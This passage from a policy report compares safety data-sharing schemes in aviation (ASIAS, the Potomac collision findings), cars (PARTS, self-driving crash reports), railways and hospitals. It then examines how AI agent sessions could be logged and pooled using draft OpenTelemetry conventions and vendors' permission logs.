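Safety reports are a harder test of whether sharing can be compulsory, because they depend on people, but the European Union requires many of them. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report specified kinds of safety event, normally within 72 hours, and organisations must pass those reports to the authorities. People can report other hazards voluntarily. According to *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the United States has no comparable scheme, and ASRS fills some of the gap.

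The regulation combines this duty with just culture, the principle that employers and authorities should not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An employer may not penalise someone because of a report, and governments should not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or an obvious and severe disregard of risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law also still applies.

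The regulation would almost certainly protect the crew of the invented flight if they had set the flaps late because they were busy with a radio call. It probably would not protect a captain who switched off the terrain warning because it was annoying, then descended through cloud among the hills. Many real cases fall between these, and people disagree about who should decide them. During the dispute at American, the pilots' union said it would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless". A European airline and its pilots could have the same argument, because someone still has to apply the legal definition.

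A duty to report also has little effect if nobody notices when people ignore it. Flight data can reveal missing reports. Under IFALPA's template, if the recordings show an event that clearly called for a report and the crew filed none, the airline can ask the union to request one. The airline must then treat the late report as if the pilot had filed it on time, so the pilot loses nothing by complying. The report gives the airline an explanation of the event, which the recording lacks.

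Europe's approach suggests that people often confuse whether reporting is voluntary with whether it is safe for the person who reports. The Flight Safety Foundation and others once estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. Such a precise figure is hard to believe, and the Foundation was campaigning for legal protection when it publicised it. Even if the figure is right, it estimates the effect of punishing participants, not of making reporting mandatory. In Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, also put protection first, saying that organisations needed to know that sharing would not lead to enforcement action.

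Still, the law can more easily make pilots file reports than make them write frank ones. A pilot who writes only "Unstable approach, continued to landing" might satisfy a legal duty without explaining why it happened.

### Monitoring, sharing and publishing

A law can require an airline to monitor its own flights, share the data with others, or publish it. It can impose any of these duties without the others, and considering them separately makes the argument over voluntary programs clearer.

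| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its own flights | Voluntary | Compulsory for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg |
| Share routine flight data with a pool | Voluntary, through ASIAS | Voluntary, through Data4Safety |
| Publish its flight data | No duty | No duty |

The two systems therefore differ mostly in the first row of the table. A European airline must analyse its recordings, but it can decide whether to contribute them to Data4Safety, which EASA (2024) describes as a voluntary partnership between the agency, European governments and the industry. Nine more countries and the first eight airports joined in October 2024. As in the United States, a third party holds the data. EASA chose it, and a panel of programme members supervises it, according to EASA's *2024 – An exciting year ahead for Data4Safety*.

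The airlines' international trade association, IATA, runs its own data pool, Flight Data Exchange. The pool is part of a larger collection that also holds accident records, audit findings and reports of ground damage. *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, a study for the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), found that more than 470 organisations contributed to the collection in about 2016, including over 90% of IATA's member airlines. The share that contributed flight recordings may have been lower, because an airline could count as a participant without sharing any.

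Since all three pools rely on volunteers, none can show whether a compulsory pool would work. The best argument for keeping them voluntary is that members can leave if someone breaks the rules. Airlines and pilots used the threat of leaving to obtain the FAA's enforcement rule in 2001. Members of a compulsory pool could not leave, so they would have to rely on the law to protect them. The law could do so in principle, and Congress moved in this direction in 2024 when it extended confidentiality to safety information that companies must submit. A compulsory pool would also fill the gaps left by those who don't volunteer, including any airlines that stay out because their figures are poor.

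Strong legal protection could probably achieve much of what voluntary membership now does for recordings. It would work less well where analysts need an airline's help to understand an odd result, or a pilot's account of why it happened.

Publication is a separate choice, and pilots have accepted more of it than airlines have. Anyone can search the ASRS database and read pilots' descriptions of their own mistakes, after NASA has removed identifying details. The database contains only about 7% of the reports NASA receives, and NASA's analysts choose which ones. There is no public database of airlines' pooled flight data, even as averages with company names removed.

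## Has pooled flight data made flying safer?

Airlines' pooled data is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether dangerous events have become rarer since the airlines began sharing it. Airlines joined ASIAS gradually, but even MITRE would struggle to compare members fairly with airlines that had not yet joined. It gets flight data only from members, and the airlines that joined first may already have been the most careful. The best evidence therefore comes from a few individual hazards whose history is public.

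### Needless terrain warnings near Oakland

A terrain warning system compares an aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and alerts the crew if the aircraft seems likely to hit it. Aviation Week's *CAST Tackles New And Old Safety Problems* reports that in the late 2000s, pilots descending through the mountains towards Oakland, California, kept getting these alerts. Crews mentioned the problem in their ASAP reports, which led the ASIAS board to order its first directed study (Rosenkrans, 2009, *Common Cause*). The FAA feared that crews would learn to ignore the alerts, and this fear was justified. A safety director at Southwest Airlines said that where alerts were common, some crews had decided there was no hazard at that moment and carried on without responding.

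Controllers' instructions were only part of the cause. The study also found that several of the FAA's minimum vectoring altitudes, the lowest heights at which controllers may direct an aircraft by radar, were badly set for the surrounding terrain. Don Gunther, a Continental Airlines vice president who co-chaired the ASIAS board, said that airlines' own analyses of the alerts would not have revealed these mistakes.

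The FAA then searched for the same pattern at every American airport certified for airline service, and found it at others near mountains. It planned to correct the altitudes, design more precise approach paths around high ground, and urge airlines to update their warning software and install GPS receivers. Jay Pardee, the FAA's head of safety analysis, expected these changes to eliminate more than 98% of the needless alerts.

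The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) adopted the first remedy as a formal assignment in August 2009. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) gave the FAA's air traffic branch a year to study the altitudes at the worst sites and another year to change them. CAST estimated that the work would take the equivalent of two full-time staff and has since marked every step complete.

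This is strong evidence that pooling data can reveal a hazard that the members would have missed separately, but the evidence that it made flying safer is weaker. Pardee's 98% was a forecast, and CAST's summary of the remedy doesn't include a count of alerts afterwards. CAST concluded that software already on sale could prevent most of the unwanted alerts, so the corrected altitudes mainly helped aircraft that couldn't use it. Fewer false alarms should make crews more likely to respond to a real one, but nobody can count the crashes this prevented.

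The remedy was also unusually easy, because the FAA had set the altitudes and could change them. The second directed study, approved by the board in August 2009, examined collision alerts. Analysts mapped 38,100 of them from a database of about 3 million flights and found that many resulted from closely spaced runways or from airliners sharing airspace with small aircraft and helicopters. Pardee said this problem would be hard to fix. In the crowded north-east, a fix could mean redesigning the airspace.

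### Five of 76 safety enhancements

CAST calls its agreed remedies safety enhancements. In 2013, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that only five of the 76 enhancements CAST had identified since 2007 resulted from confidential ASIAS data. Two of the five may have come from the terrain study, since CAST developed two enhancements from that study's findings. The FAA does not seem to have published a later count.

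One remedy in 15 is a modest share for a system that the FAA considered central to its safety work. But the count omits any problems that airlines find through ASIAS benchmarks and fix without involving CAST, as well as the use of ASIAS to monitor whether earlier remedies are working. The count also gives every remedy equal weight, although one may prevent far more deaths than another.

Pooled flight data can't have caused much of the fall in fatality risk that supporters of data sharing often cite. The risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS began only in October 2007. The FAA credits the fall to CAST's work, along with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. Airlines' own monitoring programs may have contributed, since some dated from the mid-1990s, but over the same decade airlines also installed FAA-mandated terrain warning systems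 and replaced older aircraft with better-equipped ones.

The safety record after 2008 looks more promising for ASIAS. Between the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. But rules and training also changed in those years, partly because of that crash. In June 2009 the FAA announced a plan to improve pilots' performance and training. The plan also encouraged more airlines to set up monitoring and reporting programs. The next year Congress passed an airline safety law. Training improved and data sharing grew at the same time, and there were too few fatal accidents to separate their effects statistically.

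Evidence from individual airlines has the same weakness. Southwest told Rosenkrans that its share of stable approaches had improved and its needless terrain warnings had fallen. Its own monitoring program had tracked these trends before it received its first ASIAS benchmarks, so they support monitoring more than pooling. When the benchmarks arrived, Southwest first had to check that every airline had measured the same thing. This was difficult even for terrain warnings, because different warning systems produce different data.

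### Prediction by 2018, then by 2025

The FAA has long wanted ASIAS to become predictive, identifying risks before they lead to an accident or even a minor incident. Under its January 2013 plan, software would automatically spot unusual trends in the warning signs of dangerous situations, such as aircraft flying too close together, by 2014. By 2016, it would pick out abnormal flights that existing risk models missed, and by 2018 it would estimate the overall likelihood of each type of dangerous situation.

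The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that the FAA did not expect to fully integrate predictive capabilities until 2025, seven years behind schedule. ASIAS already covered 99% of airline operations by the FAA's estimate, so a shortage of members was not the main obstacle. The auditors also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. The agency began redesigning the system in 2025 and does not seem to have announced that it met that year's target.

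Accidents are too rare to show whether such predictions work, but the FAA could test them on more common events. If the software forecast that unstable approaches at an airport would double after a change in the arrival route, the FAA could record the forecast in advance, compare it with the next few months of flights, and publish the results without naming any airline. Until it publishes a test like this, outsiders have little reason to count prediction among the benefits of ASIAS.

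### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American Airlines, had a flight data monitoring program and belonged to ASIAS.

The helicopter was flying along the river's east bank on Route 4, a charted path with an altitude limit of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed further over the water. The Black Hawk was above the limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. Controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, and this crew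 probably mistook another aircraft for the jet.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists several causes, including the route's position and the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. It also lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. The table shows what investigators found in each set of records about encounters near the airport.

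| Record | Encounters near the airport | Who held it | Could ASIAS use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines | Yes |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic branch | Yes |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic branch | Yes |
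| NASA's ASRS database | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | NASA | Yes, as public data |
| Airlines' flight recordings | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 commands to climb or descend, all caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines | Yes |
| Radar data in ARIA, the FAA's risk-screening software | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic branch | Yes, but it did not actively monitor them |
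| Radar data in PDARS, a system used mainly to study efficiency | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic branch | No |
| Army near-miss reports | None | Army | No |

The rows overlap, because a pilot, a controller and a radar may all have recorded the same event. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. The analysts counted every time an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, even if the helicopter's crew could see the airliner and had agreed to avoid it. Only 85 encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and in all of them the airliner was arriving.

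Some of the evidence was public. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter on the approach to another runway at the airport, with no warning from the controllers. The pilot wrote: "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic." (DCA is the airport's code.)

### Why the warnings led to nothing

The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS were both monitoring collision risk at airports nationwide. Neither had identified Washington as unusual, because their analyses combined all traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. By one common measure, the airport looked safer than average. Its airliners received 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. An airport-wide rate had also obscured the hard landings at Bristol.

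That measure could also miss encounters close to the ground. An airliner's collision avoidance system gives no commands below about 900 feet, so a jet could pass just above a helicopter on Route 4 without adding to the count. The system gives simpler traffic alerts at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't save them in their flight recordings. ASIAS had detected some risk near bridges farther from the runways, where airliners were higher.

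The radar data did not have this gap. The FAA and MITRE had built ARIA to screen the data automatically and send the riskiest encounters to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. According to the NTSB, the reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. If a helicopter pilot had properly accepted responsibility for avoiding an airliner, a reviewer could find nothing to correct even if the two aircraft passed very close.

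In 2022 the FAA added a step in which analysts would look for patterns among the flagged encounters and tell the control towers involved. It suspended the process after three months to revise it, and had not adopted it nationwide by the time of the NTSB's report in January 2026.

The companies and crews involved knew much less than the FAA. PSA looked at ASIAS figures every month, but they took three to six months to appear, and the airline had no access to the radar data. The Army did not belong to ASIAS. Its helicopter brigade in Washington had no flight data monitoring program, although Defense Department policy required one. An Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. Such a program would probably have shown how often the Army's helicopters flew too high. The FAA analysed 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened and found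 that 260 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an airliner's collision alert, because nobody told them. After one operator found out, it changed its procedures to make such alerts less likely. This suggests that faster sharing could have reduced the risk even without changing the route.

But some people at the airport had understood the danger for years. In 2013 a regional jet came within 200 feet of a military helicopter in the same area and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Tower controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Members told the NTSB that senior managers gave them little explanation of why this never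 happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for places on the ground.

FAA rules also required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one. A former quality specialist at the tower told them managers had often discouraged staff from reporting aircraft that flew too close together, because the reports made the tower look bad. If so, the controllers' reports in the table understate the problem.

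The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of it both made the risk harder to identify. Limited access was a serious problem for PSA and the Army. But the FAA's air traffic branch could have seen the danger from its own radar data, its controllers' reports and a proposal to move the route, even if confidentiality kept some airline recordings from its staff.

### The NTSB's recommendations

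The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern data:

- The FAA should define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations.
- It should promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a collision avoidance command, while the records still exist.
- The Department of Transportation's Inspector General should audit how air traffic facilities manage safety and share data, and the FAA should then make sure that they include outside operators.
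- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots so rarely file safety reports.

A common definition would let the FAA compare airports. The 15,214 encounters near Washington are alarming, but nobody can tell how unusual they were without counting encounters the same way at other airports with helicopter routes. The proposed database would also be public, unlike ASIAS. The NTSB did not ask airlines to publish their flight recordings, and the FAA wouldn't need them because its radars track aircraft whether or not operators volunteer data.

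*US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" in September 2026. The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule requiring the equipment. The article does not list the other unacceptable responses, so it is unclear how the board rated the FAA's responses on data sharing.

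The FAA had already gone further than the NTSB's first urgent request by removing the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. By September 2026 it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing them in six others. In Senate testimony, its administrator, Bedford, promised to eliminate "silos which hinder transparency and information sharing" and described a new organisation to manage safety across the agency. The Inspector General planned to begin the audit of the air traffic branch by September, according to The Air Current. Congress had not agreed on a law by mid-September. The House had passed one bill 396 to 10, while a rival bill had passed the Senate unanimously but fallen one vote short in the House.

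Serious problems remained in November. A National Academies committee, which Congress had asked to study Washington's airspace, found that the airport's controllers had not assigned an altitude to any helicopter during four recent days. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), the committee had noticed the same omission in recordings from the night of the collision. According to the helicopter chart, controllers will assign altitudes, but the FAA had inserted "should" before each altitude printed on it, which makes those altitudes optional in the agency's usage. Under the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA, the same altitudes were mandatory.

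The committee learned this from tower visits, interviews and about 19,000 pages of FAA documents. A flight recorder could show that a helicopter was too high, but not that a controller had failed to give its crew an altitude, so more pooled flight data alone would not have revealed this problem.

### Who has to act on a warning

The same branch of the FAA was responsible for the altitudes near Oakland and for Route 4. The main difference was that someone had to report back in the Oakland case. CAST gave the branch a specific task with a deadline and recorded when it was finished. In the Route 4 case, the Washington controllers had also identified a hazard and proposed a remedy, but their working group was informal, and the FAA had no process that required senior managers to accept the proposal or explain why they hadn't.

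An airline that neglects an adverse trend risks losing the FAA's approval for its monitoring program. The FAA's air traffic branch also had an overseer, but it was another FAA office. ASIAS could supply figures to the airlines and the air traffic branch, but it could not make either change anything.

Giving ASIAS that power might drive members away. It would also be a poor way to handle the false alarms that any system searching millions of flights will produce. A duty to reply would be less drastic. Whoever controls the route, procedure or equipment involved would have to decide by a deadline whether to act, and give reasons for refusing. The duty would apply to the organisation that receives the warning, so it need not expose the airlines that supplied the data.

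The FAA already has a similar duty when a warning comes from the NTSB. Federal law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing, with reasons if it refuses. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had no right to such an answer. The board can't compel the FAA to agree, as the dispute over ADS-B In shows, but Congress and the victims' families know which recommendations the agency has resisted.

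## Have other industries copied the arrangement?

Carmakers in the United States have copied the arrangement most closely. In 2017 a group of them joined MITRE and the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to explore how to adapt ASIAS to cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) followed in 2018. Companies that build self-driving cars share far less. Railways and hospitals have had mixed results with confidential reporting.

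### Thirteen carmakers with one vote each

PARTS started with six carmakers. Subaru and Mazda had joined by January 2021, according to MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America’s Roads Expands*. Thirteen carmakers have now contributed data at some point, including Tesla and Volkswagen. The participating companies sell about 90% of new vehicles in the United States, according to NHTSA's *PARTS* page.

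A board makes decisions by consensus, with one vote for each carmaker and one for NHTSA. NHTSA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation, pays the whole cost but gets no extra authority. Carmakers can leave whenever they like. NHTSA can fine carmakers or order them to recall vehicles, so these terms probably reassure them, but the terms could also let one member block a study that might embarrass it.

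PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) sets out who sees what. MITRE holds the data and leads the analysis. All members receive pooled, anonymous results, and each carmaker also gets private benchmarks for its own vehicles. The Department of Transportation sees only the pooled results. A Honda engineer could therefore learn through PARTS that Honda's emergency braking was worse than average, but NHTSA could not. The regulator's access is as limited as the FAA's access to airline data, but the public can see more than it can of airline data because PARTS publishes reports on its main findings.

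### Matching equipment lists to police reports

Carmakers share much less revealing data than airlines do. For each vehicle, a carmaker tells MITRE which driver assistance features it has, when the company built and sold it, and whether it went to a private buyer or a fleet. The nearest equivalent of flight data would be recordings of ordinary driving, which PARTS has only begun to explore. NHTSA and the Michigan State Police supply crash data from police reports, and MITRE matches these to the carmakers' records using each vehicle's 17-digit identification number.

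PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, used equipment data on 98 million vehicles and police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Nine of the 11 carmakers then participating supplied data for it, so PARTS, like ASIAS, has members that don't contribute to everything. The study covered a category of vehicle only if at least three carmakers had models in it. With only two, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

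Police reports give the number of crashes but not the number of miles driven, so PARTS faces the missing denominator that also troubles counts of AI incidents. Researchers can get round it with a control group of crashes that the feature shouldn't affect. To study automatic emergency braking, which stops a car from running into the one ahead, they might use cars that someone else hit from behind. Suppose that among cars with the feature, 600 ran into the car ahead and 1,200 were in control crashes, while among cars without it there were 1,000 of each. The estimated reduction is:

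1 − (600 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 0.5, or 50%

The control crashes stand in for miles driven, on the assumption that a car driven twice as far gets hit twice as often. The estimate would be too high if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind.

PARTS has since checked this kind of estimate against actual mileage. NHTSA reports that a study using individual vehicles' mileage and on-board sensor data put the reduction in rear-end crashes at 50%, compared with 48% from the established crash-based method. The close agreement is good evidence that a well-chosen substitute for mileage can work, at least for this feature, but the researchers could confirm this only because they eventually got the mileage data.

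### Braking that works, except on ice

The largest study, published in January 2025, found that vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) calls the study the most comprehensive of its kind. Braking systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes involving them by only 9%. A later study, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found that emergency braking prevented an even larger share of rear-end crashes with injuries, up to 60% in the newest models.

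In an August 2026 study, PARTS looked for conditions in which the features might work less well. If, to use invented figures, 30% of all cars in the data had emergency braking but 40% of the cars that hit someone on icy roads did, the feature might be less effective on ice than elsewhere. PARTS found equipped cars overrepresented in rear-end crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These findings give carmakers specific conditions to investigate but don't establish a cause. PARTS could not tell whether a feature was switched on at the time of the crash, and it did not account for improvements in the technology between model years.

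The pool has kept growing. A November 2026 report from PARTS covered about 139 million vehicles and 256 models, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026), a press release from the market research firm DataM Intelligence. The report found emergency braking on more than 99% of the 2025 models in the data. This is a problem for researchers, who will soon have hardly any new cars without the feature to use for comparison.

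PARTS has published more evidence than ASIAS on whether safety measures work. But it answers an easier question, because its members already knew what the safety features were for, while ASIAS also looks for hazards nobody has identified. The published results also don't show that pooling data made cars safer. Emergency braking improved over the years studied, but carmakers were competing to improve it anyway.

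### Why self-driving car companies keep their crash data

Companies that build self-driving cars have records much closer to flight data, including sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes, but they rarely share them. *My Precious Crash Data* examines why they shared so little even though software tools for sharing already existed. It draws on interviews with twelve employees of these companies who worked with the records every day.

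One barrier to sharing was that the data reveals much about how a company's machine learning models work and where they fail, because engineers choose, label and organise records of dangerous moments to improve those models. The dataset is also expensive to make. The interviewees described sharing as politically difficult even between teams at the same company, which suggests that having a neutral party hold the data would not solve the whole problem.

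The other barrier was competition. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their company, not as a public good. The ability to avoid a crash is a large part of a self-driving car company's product. Airlines, by contrast, buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers and compete mainly on fares, routes and service, so a rival gains little from learning how often another airline's approaches are unstable.

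Twelve interviews can identify reasons for secrecy but can't show how common each one is, and the people who handle data don't necessarily decide company policy. Still, the explanation fits what the companies do, since most of the datasets they have released consist of everyday driving and leave out the dangerous moments.

The study's main proposal is for companies, regulators and researchers to agree on which safety knowledge should be public and which can stay private. A shared virtual platform could then hold crash-prone road situations without records of how any company's software handled them. If one company's car nearly hit a cyclist who came out from behind a bus, the company could contribute the layout of the street and the movements of the bus and the cyclist. Its competitors could then test their own software in the same situation without learning about the first company's model.

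The study also suggests using universities as intermediaries, helping companies with the cost of preparing data, and standardizing safety assessments, which could give companies a reason to contribute. These ideas are plausible, but the interviews don't show whether they would be enough to persuade companies. The virtual platform's library of dangerous situations doesn't show how often they occur, which matters for the comparison with airlines.

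### Crashes that companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, and it publishes the reports. The order covers both self-driving cars and systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash may have to be reported if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

Since an amendment relaxed the terms in June 2025, companies have had five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, if the damage to property is likely to exceed $1,000. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential business information, including the software version and the written account of what happened, which is often the most useful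 part for someone trying to learn from a crash.

The order produced a public list of crashes across competing companies, which voluntary sharing had not done. But some reports have been incomplete. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

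Compulsory reports also tend to contain little detail. *My Precious Crash Data* found that companies share little beyond what the law requires, and that official forms often ask only for general facts, such as the month of the crash and whether anyone was hurt. European rules go further by requiring "black boxes" in new vehicles with higher levels of automation, but even these don't record the location or trajectory in detail, as the data an airline uses to investigate an unstable approach does.

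The federal order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so the crash reports alone don't give a crash rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage anyway. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026). The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needed improvement. Companies with good safety records have more reason to publish their mileage than those with poor ones, so voluntary mileage figures are likely to come from the safest companies.

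### Close calls on the railways

American railways borrowed more from ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system, than from ASIAS. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, through which railway workers report mistakes and hazards that could have caused an accident. NASA now receives the reports and removes the names. At each railway, a team of managers, union representatives and federal officials studies the reports and recommends changes. Neither the railway nor the regulator may punish a worker for a close call that qualifies for the program, but accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify.

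The regulator evaluated the early sites and found fewer incidents at some of them and better relations between workers and managers. However, these railways had chosen to take part and may have been more ready than most to change. By 2024 about two dozen railways had joined, mostly passenger lines and small freight companies.

The largest freight railways stayed out for years. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven promised to join. A year later, only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had agreed to take part, each with a trial covering a fraction of its workforce. The companies wanted to discipline workers who repeated a mistake or reported one that managers already knew about, and the unions refused. Airlines and pilots had fought over the same issue in 2008. The railways already had a regulator, a trusted body to hold the reports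 and a working example in aviation, but these did not settle the dispute over discipline.

### Hospitals with a privilege in court

American hospitals have the legal protection that airlines failed to get from the courts. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send information about errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, independent bodies that analyse it and advise on prevention. Material prepared for them is confidential, and a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it for a lawsuit, even in a state court. The protection has exceptions, including one for some criminal cases, and does not cover ordinary medical records.

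Courts have disagreed about the limits of the privilege. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that hospitals could not use it to withhold reports that state law required them to keep, even if the hospitals had also sent those reports to a patient safety organisation. The ruling shows that a privilege designed for voluntary reports can weaken when another law requires the same information.

In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. The last two findings are opinions from hospitals that had chosen to take part, not measurements of patient harm. The inspector general also found that a planned national database had been slow to develop. Dozens of organisations collected the reports, and many did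 not use the government's standard format. Hospitals therefore had little of the national picture that ASIAS gets from having a single neutral keeper.

### Five attempts compared

The table sets these attempts beside the original.

| System | Who takes part | Would the data expose what rivals compete on? | Shared physical setting | Regulator already in place | Neutral keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
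| ASIAS | Over 200 operators, including most large airlines | Very little | Yes: airports, routes and aircraft types | Yes | MITRE |
| PARTS | 13 carmakers so far | Somewhat, but members share mostly equipment lists | Yes: public roads | Yes | MITRE |
| Self-driving crash reports | Every company the order covers | Yes, if companies shared full recordings | Partly: each company operates in certain cities | Yes | None |
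| Railway close calls | About two dozen railways by 2024 | Very little | Partly: large freight railways mostly run on their own track | Yes | NASA |
| Patient safety organisations | 59% of general hospitals in 2019 | Somewhat, through reputation | Mostly no | Yes | Dozens |

All five industries already had a regulator, so having one can't explain why some shared more than others. A neutral keeper seems to be necessary for voluntary sharing on this scale, since each of the four voluntary systems has at least one, but the freight railways show that it isn't sufficient. The number of companies also matters, since PARTS can cover most of the American market with 13 members, while a system for hospitals has to recruit thousands.

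Companies can interpret each other's data more easily when they operate in the same setting, such as a runway that several airlines use. But two hospitals may have different infection rates because one treats sicker patients, so an analyst has to adjust for the difference in patients before either hospital can learn much from the comparison.

The sharpest contrast is between PARTS and the self-driving car companies, which share the same roads and federal regulator. They differ mainly in how much the shared data would reveal. PARTS began with equipment lists and only later worked with mileage and sensor data. ASIAS also asked less of its members at first. Self-driving car companies might accept a similar start, sharing mileage and descriptions of dangerous road situations well before they would hand over their sensor recordings.

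## Could AI agent activity be counted and pooled like flights?

The number of sessions a company's AI agents complete is the closest equivalent to flight mileage, and many companies could already count it. What happens within those sessions is harder to count, because an agent's log mixes software labels with private text, whereas a flight recorder stores physical measurements such as speed and altitude. Several companies may also each hold part of an agent's log.

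### The record of one tool call

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for software logs, has drafted standard names for the information an agent produces. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single operations such as a tool call, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers an agent's whole run. The table uses invented values to show how the draft would record the moment when the coding agent that repaired an online shop's checkout page changed the customer database.

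| Information | Example | Place in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name and version | Checkout Fixer, 2.1 | Included when available |
| AI model | The model the agent called | Included when available |
| Session identifier | A code shared by every step of the session | Included when available |
| Type of operation | Tool call | Required |
| Tool | Database client | Recommended |
| Duration | Two seconds | Included |
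| Error | None | Required if the operation fails |
| Text the model read and wrote, in tokens | 18,000 and 650 | Recommended |
| Command sent to the tool | The instruction that changed the records | Only if someone switches it on |
| Tool's reply | The number of records changed | Only if someone switches it on |
| Programmer's request | "Fix the checkout page" | Only if someone switches it on |
| Who approved the action | The programmer | No field |
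| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes, from last night's backup | No field |

Software that follows the draft leaves out commands, replies and prompts by default because they are often large and sensitive. The default log would therefore show that an agent used a database tool for two seconds without an error, but not whether it corrected one address or deleted every customer record.

The last two rows matter most for safety. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which listed these fields before they moved to a separate repository, has no field for human approval or for whether an action can be undone.

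Some products fill the first gap with their own fields. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide for administrators of its Cowork agent, describes a log entry for each permission decision. The entry records "accept" or "reject" and whether the decision came from a setting, an automatic script or the user. OpenAI's coding agent Codex logs similar decisions, but the example in Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) uses the label "approved". Cline, another coding agent, uses a third set of event names.

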